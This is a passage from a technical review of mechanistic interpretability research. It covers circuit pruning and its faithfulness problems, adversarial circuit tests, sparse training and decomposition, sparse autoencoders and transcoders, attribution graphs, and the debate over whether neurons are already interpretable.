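The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. If Leo went to the shop and Alex (a male name in this dataset) urged him, the rule based on the first name gives "him" and the rule based on the second gives "her". The full model scored 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it could not have relied mainly on the second name.

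Drori ran the pruning 100 times on opposite-gender prompts, with different random starting points, and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits used the rule based on the second name, even though they came from the same model as the circuits that did better.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning set would probably fix this case. But Drori could see the ambiguity because the task is simple, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which prompts to add. The full model may also use both rules, which would fit its lower score on same-gender prompts. In that case, pruning sometimes kept a real but minor part of the computation and removed the part that usually determines the answer.

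The result is similar to the tie between {A} and {B} in the OR network, except that here the candidates give different answers on new prompts.

### How layer norm helps a small circuit

A transformer normally applies layer norm before each component and before producing its logits. Layer norm divides a vector by a measure of its size, which puts large and small vectors on the same scale. Drori found that layer norm can make a few nodes look as effective as many.

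Suppose that the vector entering the final layer norm has size 10, and that 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer. Their total is 5, which becomes 0.5 after division. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes has a total of 0.5. If the vector's size were still 10, this would become 0.05, and the circuit would favour the right answer only weakly. But pruning has also removed most of what made the vector large. If its size falls to 1, dividing by 1 leaves 0.5, so five nodes have the same effect as 50. (The numbers are again invented.)

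To close this loophole, Drori recorded the sizes in the full model and made the pruned model divide by those instead. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender prompts in a model 3,072 channels wide, but worse in one with 1,024 channels. The worse result surprised Drori, who suggests that lucky or unlucky settings of the pruning method might explain the difference. Fixing the sizes removes one way for a circuit to score well without being faithful, but other ways evidently remain.

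### How much of the criticism reaches the original circuits

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Drori chose zero after finding that it usually gave smaller circuits. This surprised a commenter who had generally seen smaller circuits with averages in similar experiments. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the one for choosing "he" or "she" would then have had around 100 nodes. Averages would probably also leave less room for the layer-norm loophole, because the removed nodes would still contribute to the vector's size.

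Drori also used two-layer models trained on stories and tested them on three new tasks, so the experiments do not show that the string-closing or bracket-counting circuits are wrong. The failure on long lists is good evidence for the bracket-counting circuit because it occurred in the full model. For most of the other 17 circuits, size is the only evidence in favor of sparse training, and it is the evidence that Drori's results weaken most.

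Drori blames the pruning method and says that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to optimise it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One candidate measure was the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit includes. Every circuit Drori examined scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep the network's activity in its normal range, so Drori did not trust that measure either.

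Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful. The circuits did not meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that values treated as equivalent in an explanation be interchangeable, and that any node treated as irrelevant be replaceable with any value it takes on the training text. They argue that replacing nodes with their averages is a reasonable compromise because an unusual internal state should harm performance much more often than it helps. Drori's nonsense circuit gives reason to doubt that argument, at least for zero ablation, because pruning can search for the unusual states that help.

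### Testing with an adversary

Another commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems in a different kind of circuit, proposed a harder test. The usual test removes everything outside the circuit at once, which lets a search keep one member of a cancelling pair and discard the other.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two nodes, P and Q, where P contributes 5 and Q contributes −5. The full network outputs 0. Someone who wants a circuit that outputs 5 can get one by pruning Q, even though the full network never outputs 5. With enough cancelling parts, pruning could produce almost any result.

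In the proposed test, the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary (in practice, an optimisation procedure) chooses which of the others to ablate to try to make the result as bad as possible. In the example, the adversary would leave Q running, the output would return to 0, and the circuit would fail. According to the commenter, the test also makes it unnecessary to fix the layer-norm sizes. An unrestricted adversary could break a good circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it use one choice for a whole batch of prompts.

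This resembles the verification used by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, but it uses an adversary to search for a failure instead of proving that none exists. The search gives less certainty but works on larger networks.

Three months after Drori's post, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made such an adversary part of training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix of an existing model into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece reads one pattern from its input and writes one pattern to its output. For every token, VPD estimates how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g may then run at any strength m in the range

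g ≤ m ≤ 1.

A piece with importance 1 always runs at full strength, and a piece with importance 0 can run at any strength or not at all. The adversary chooses the strengths that move the model's output furthest from the original. Training reduces this worst-case difference while keeping the importances as low as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues' method counts two parts, P and Q, as important if they can be removed together but not separately. Subset-minimality, from the previous section, would count both as unnecessary. The circuit without P and Q is enough to reproduce the output, but the circuit that includes them also explains what happens when someone disables only P.

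They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and built circuits from the resulting pieces. In a post about the work, Bushnaq reports that the adversary seemed important for finding the right nodes, which casts some doubt on circuits from most other methods. The model was dense, so these results do not show whether weight-sparse models would keep their advantage under an adversarial test. One commenter questioned whether VPD could separate mechanisms that are active on most tokens. Bushnaq replied that it should be able to in theory but might not yet do so in practice.

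### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Most people use dense models, so a readable sparse model is more useful if it also helps to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge is a pair of maps, one that converts the dense model's internal vector into the sparse model's and one that does the reverse. They also trained on hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, so that these runs would match the dense model's output.

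They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. For a prompt containing a string opened with a double quotation mark, they set the channel that records the type of quotation mark to the value it takes for a single one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

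These experiments show that the sparse model can help people find directions that affect the dense model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that both models have the same circuit, since two networks can represent the kind of quotation mark in compatible ways but compute it differently. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest training bridged models only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as those involving deception, because covering everything a large model does would take too much compute.

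### Retraining a model until it is sparse

Instead of training a second model, we could make the existing one sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. Their edges are links between two tokens within one head, and each has a gate that is either open or closed. The probability that the gate between tokens i and j is open is

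σ(qᵢ · kⱼ),

where q and k are the query and key vectors and σ converts any number into a probability. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates but must keep the model's loss below a set limit. When the loss is too high, the pressure towards sparsity falls automatically.

GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits that accounted for 90% of the logit difference on tasks such as indirect object identification. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. The original GPT-2 small needed 61 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, while its sparse version needed 9. For each model, they reported results from whichever ablation method, zero or mean, gave the smallest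 circuits.

This approach takes much less computation than training from scratch. Each model took one or two weeks on a single graphics processor. But the readable circuit is the new model's, and it differs from the original's. Draye and colleagues found that only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. The most important attention edges within a head overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random.

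Draye and colleagues do not aim to preserve the original circuit, and they see differences in the sparse model's circuit as an expected result of reorganising the computation. This is reasonable if people go on to use the sparse model, since its circuits describe the model in use, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know why the original model did something.

### Splitting weights without a new model

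Yan, Huang and colleagues try to stay closer to the original. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), they replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB.

The method fits two matrices, A and B, so that their product AB gives nearly the same outputs as the weight matrix W on a small sample of the model's activity. Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit, which reads from a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. These units can serve as nodes in a circuit.

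When Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix, their circuits had fewer connections than those from VPD or from transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate an MLP. They compared the methods at settings where the model predicted text equally well after the replacement. The result held in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used a modified version of VPD because the original did not preserve the model's predictions closely enough when applied to a single matrix.

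They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The small errors accumulated, so they retrained the nonzero values without adding any connections. The table compares the results with those of a model trained to be sparse from scratch. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Model | Tokens of text used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 small | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
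| Decomposed, then retrained | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse from scratch | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The token counts leave out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2 small. Still, decomposing an existing dense model takes far less compute than training a sparse one. The two models' circuits were about equally small on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the indirect-object and docstring tasks, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its score or even improved it, while removing them from the decomposed model reduced performance.

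The comparison is weaker evidence about the models Gao and colleagues studied, because about 32% of the weights here were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in their sparsest models, and the version trained from scratch had no limit on activity. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the model it came from, so the scores measure faithfulness to the decomposed model. Retraining may make that model work less like the original, even as it improves the predictions.

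Having few connections does not guarantee that a circuit's units have a clear meaning. Yan and colleagues examined six units that ranked highly for the greater-than task and related four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two seemed to respond to grammar or names. The result is encouraging for a method that does not train units to be interpretable, but the sample is small, and Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that every unit has one meaning.

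### A language model with readable neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire for a given token, so individual neurons tend to specialise.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to describe, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to judge which new pieces of text would activate that neuron. The language model was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so most of the improvement came from limiting activity.

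Circuits in this model can be very small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. When every other neuron was set to zero, eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability. Some respond to words in the prompt, one to hunger, and others promote verbs such as "eat". Strongly reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts, and 14 had a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer that met the same standard. The median circuit size was 12 neurons.

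Each of these circuits explains a single prediction, so it is less general than the string-closing circuit. The nodes are all MLP neurons, so the circuits don't show how attention moves information between words. Korznikov and colleagues searched for neurons that kept one answer likely under zero ablation, much as Drori's pruning did, so the circuits could have some of the same faults. The experiment with the hunger neuron is some evidence against this, but it covers only one neuron in one circuit.

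Korznikov and colleagues mainly intend the model as a testbed. Its MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them. A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, found vectors with an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the output from itself, reached 0.47. Unlike InterpBench, the testbed has no known circuits, so researchers can use it to test whether a method finds the right parts but not whether it connects them correctly.

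They also used it to study superposition by training a dense MLP to imitate a sparse MLP with eight times as many neurons. Most of a dense neuron's activity came from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. This supports the idea that neurons become hard to read when a network has to fit many features into a small space.

Making the network wider can offset some of the cost of sparsity. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss roughly followed

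loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the MLP's width relative to the residual stream and K is the number of neurons that can fire at once. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The models were all small and learned only from children's stories, so it is uncertain whether the same trade-off holds for larger models or more abstract features.

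## Circuits drawn in learned features or in neurons

Sparse training produces a new model, but researchers often want to understand a model they already have. They can leave that model unchanged and redraw its computational graph with different nodes. The choice of nodes limits how readable any circuit can be, because even a small circuit explains little if each of its attention heads performs several unrelated functions.

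Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons with several meanings. Suppose a network stores three features in two neurons. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When the first feature has strength 1, a component that reads the second direction gets cos 120°, or −0.5, instead of 0. This interference does little harm if a later step discards negative values and the features rarely occur together. But both neurons respond to more than one feature, so neither has a single description.

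Even without superposition, a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws this distinction. A network with two features and two neurons has room to give each feature its own neuron, but it could still mix them so that both neurons respond to both features.

### Learning new nodes

If features are directions and not single neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns them by rewriting the model's internal vector x as

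x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where each v is a feature's direction, each f is its strength, b is a constant and ε is the error left over. Training keeps the error small and penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. There can be many more features than dimensions. People then describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used the features as circuit nodes. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. However, some of these nodes were error terms, which are whole vectors that nobody has described, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The scores also covered only layer 2 onward, because features in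 the earliest layers often respond to particular words that the test sentences may not contain.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node to get a graph small enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and was easy to explain. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of a clause that modifies the subject, such as "that the managers like", and others promote the matching verb. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it did not account for most of the behaviour.

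Reading features was still useful. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data that let it use gender instead. A person looked through the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

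### From describing vectors to imitating computation

SAE features describe the vectors before and after an MLP but not what the MLP does. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features, so it can replace the MLP.

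A transcoder imitates a computation, and it can produce the right output by a different method from the original. This risk is new because an SAE only has to describe what a vector contains. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, says researchers underappreciated the risk at first.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer *l* is therefore

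ŷ(*l*) = W(1→*l*) a(1) + W(2→*l*) a(2) + … + W(*l*→*l*) a(*l*),

where a(*k*) is the activity of the features that read at layer *k*, and W(*k*→*l*) contains their output weights for layer *l*. Training minimises the squared error in these predictions plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature, the penalty is

λ tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a),

where a is the feature's activity, ‖W‖ is the length of all its output weights strung together as one vector, and λ and c are settings.

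A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes graphs shorter because its features can write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The CLT merged these into features at layer 1.

### Building an attribution graph

At Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Replacing every MLP with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, but small errors also build up from layer to layer and reduce agreement.

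For that reason, they studied a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they built separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the sizes by which layer norm divides.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's prediction plus an error term, which is whatever the prediction missed on this prompt.
3. Freeze the error terms, attention patterns and sizes at their recorded values.
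4. Calculate how much each node contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Freezing makes the contributions add up. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Suppose one feature with activity 2 feeds a target through a connection of 0.5, a token contributes 0.3 and an error term contributes 0.2. The target's input is 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. (These numbers are invented.) About 13% of the input then has no explanation, because nothing in the graph feeds into an error term.

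In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led to features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position, and then to features that promote "DAG".

Reading such a graph still takes a lot of work. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so even the label "promotes the word 'during'" describes a group of narrower features. They also mislabelled some features at first, such as one that responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9,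 which they took for a feature for sums ending in 5.

### What agreement on one prompt shows

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and it describes the original model only to the extent that the two work the same way. Their outputs match exactly on the chosen prompt because the error terms force them to, so the match is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Even if the transcoder had no features, the outputs would match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output.

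Ameisen and colleagues therefore report what share of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one pair of example graphs, the share was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

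A better test is to change something in both models and compare the effects. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72). One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, at whichever layer gave the largest effect, and checked only the direction of the result. They call this degree of validation very coarse.

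Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". For gift sentences, freezing attention would likewise hide the main effect of the S-Inhibition Heads, which change where the Name Movers attend. A team at Fudan University has since added nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for a small Qwen model.

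### Two steps drawn as one

A CLT can be perfectly accurate and still get the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
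- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which gives the answer.

| a and b | c and d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differ | Same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network needs both steps because i is computed only from the first layer's results. The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Four first-layer features were each active for one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote the answer directly. Four others corrected the output when one of the XORs was false. A graph of this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer in one step, as if from a lookup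 table. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, kept both steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it rises only slightly when a feature already active in the first layer also writes to another layer. If the feature's output weights have length 1 for each of two layers, their combined length is √2, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 2. For nine layers, the lengths are 3 and 9. The tanh in the penalty levels off for large values, so the extra output weights add even less. Penalising each layer's weights separately would remove the advantage of combining lengths, but a commenter on an online version of the work who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

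The evidence from trained language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's influence on the output came from the first two layers. Some of this shift toward early layers is an intended effect of a CLT. Merging a chain of Copenhagen features into the first one also moves activity to earlier layers, and that may be harmless.

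In one example, the CLT does seem to miss a step. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in a common software licence, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working alongside features for "sell" and related words. Reversing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no counterpart to the general verb features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The researchers note that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the extra structure may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

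Olah gives a reason to take that possibility seriously, in work he describes as very preliminary. He trained ordinary transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. When an input with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature for that whole input. Using one feature is sparser than using three, but the original layer has no such feature. Olah mostly prevented this by also training the transcoder to match how each output changes when each input changes slightly. This helps because the memorised feature makes the first output depend on the second input, which never happens in the original layer.

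### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

Commenters disagreed about what faithfulness means for the CLT of the Boolean network. One wanted to see an input for which the CLT and the network give different outputs, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and would have different circuits even though their outputs were always the same.

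A simple version of the shortcut fails the commenter's test. Suppose each of the four answer features has the form ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), with the signs of a, b, c and d set to match the input it detects. Each feature is 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. On the untrained input a = 3, b = c = d = 0, the network has e = 2 and so outputs 1, but all four features are 0.

In the harder case of multiplication, the two methods produce different outputs only when someone changes an intermediate result, just as forcing A to 1 distinguished the candidate circuits in the OR network. The commenter's standard is therefore enough for predicting what an unmodified model will do, but not for disabling one step or checking whether a model really works through a problem.

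### Pruning before explaining

Describing every feature in a large CLT takes a lot of compute. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) first selects the features that matter for a task, then has a language model describe only those. It scores each feature much as edge attribution patching scores edges.

A variant, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features just below the cut-off by checking whether they work well with features already selected:

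synergy(f, g) = M(f and g) − M(f) − M(g),

where M is the performance recovered. If two features recover 0.05 each but 0.40 together (invented numbers), their synergy is 0.30, and scoring them separately would undervalue both.

The table gives FAP-Synergy's results on gift sentences for different numbers of features kept per prompt. A feature counts once for each token position where it is kept.

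| Model | Measure | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | KL divergence | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With 50 features, FAP-Synergy matched the other methods with 75, which leaves a third fewer features to describe. The advantage had disappeared by 200 features. But a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.30 leaves most of the behaviour unexplained, however easy it is to describe. Chen, He and Mesgarani focus on circuits of 200 features or fewer because people struggle to understand larger ones, and at that size neither model's circuit recovered much more than half the performance.

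### The case for the network's own neurons

Circuits made of neurons don't require a second model, so they have no error terms and cannot inherit a transcoder's shortcuts. However, they may be too large or too hard to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that they can be as small as circuits of SAE features.

Much of the apparent gap came from how earlier researchers defined a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the word for any coordinate of an internal vector, including coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which makes training more likely to produce individually meaningful units. Using hidden units made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap. In Llama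 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's performance on the task.

They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

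The interventions are good evidence for the roles of those neurons. But the 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions, so we can infer little from them about the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem, because the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to keep more than 80% of the performance on subject–verb agreement.

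In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, says he now thinks its examples of superposition were mistakes. *Zoom In* showed a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons and interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature until later neurons read it back out. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

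He explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows new branches during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate poles. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity to include and on what counts as one job. The definition of one job matters for interpretability because someone who does not know a neuron's history may still see several unrelated meanings.

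Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a compatible result by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the Bible's fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes "John" in both cases, though the inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

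Other researchers are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a person could describe most neurons individually without knowing how they work together.

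The number of neurons active together also matters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token in one model, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss increase to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a complete explanation of one prediction would have far more parts.

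testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but questions the choice of prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron that has one clear job on ordinary text might do something else there.

### Connections that mislead

A network with readable neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, a circuit's nodes could be easy to interpret even when the edges between them are not.

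In the example of three features in a plane, a component that writes the first feature has a connection of −0.5 to any component that reads the second. This connection exists only because the features' directions overlap. Connections like this, which are useless or harmful to the model, are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, instead of reading the weights between features directly.

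Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" because other paths outweigh this connection. The connection doesn't involve a transcoder, so a poor choice of learned features cannot be the cause.

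Reading the circuit from its largest weights would therefore get part of it wrong. Turner and colleagues instead measured each connection's effectiveness (how much it changes the model's predictions) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises without it). The "utions" connection was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". The loss started at roughly 3.3. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised it by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

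Even so, 15% of 331 million is about 50 million connections for a single-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference would not shrink the graph much further without removing helpful connections. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only about 2.4% of the connections, still more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

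Turner and colleagues suspect that the model needs so many connections because its nodes are individual tokens. If the nodes were groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech, one connection between two groups might replace thousands between tokens.

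## Testing whether people can understand a circuit

Testing whether a person understands a circuit requires giving them an explanation of it and checking their account against the network. Most attempts don't involve a human reader. Researchers instead count the circuit's parts, test the explanation on its own, or use a language model in place of the person.

### Circuit size as a stand-in

Gao and colleagues measured the interpretability of their weight-sparse models mainly by counting edges, which they considered only a rough proxy. Siyu Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* examines whether different signs of simplicity occur together. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and then trained it further to recover some accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's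 decisions about that class when every other node was held at its average activation.

The search used learned masks, as Gao's did, with changes that address some of Drori's criticisms. It scored circuits on how well they matched the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and it stopped layer norm from amplifying the few nodes that remained. Zhang also trimmed the circuits until they all matched their models equally well, because less accurate circuits can be smaller.

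| Model | How modular the weights are | Circuit size, % of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.27 | 15.0 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 15.8 |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 15.8 |

Pruning made the model much simpler by its modularity score, which compares how cleanly the weights split into separate groups with how cleanly shuffled weights would. Its circuits also had about a third as many weights after 70% of the model's weights were pruned, and about a ninth as many after 90% were, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. However, the circuits had slightly more nodes, which Zhang considers the units a reader must interpret. This increase held in most of the settings Zhang tried, but it was no longer clear for one of the 90% models when values from other images replaced the averages.

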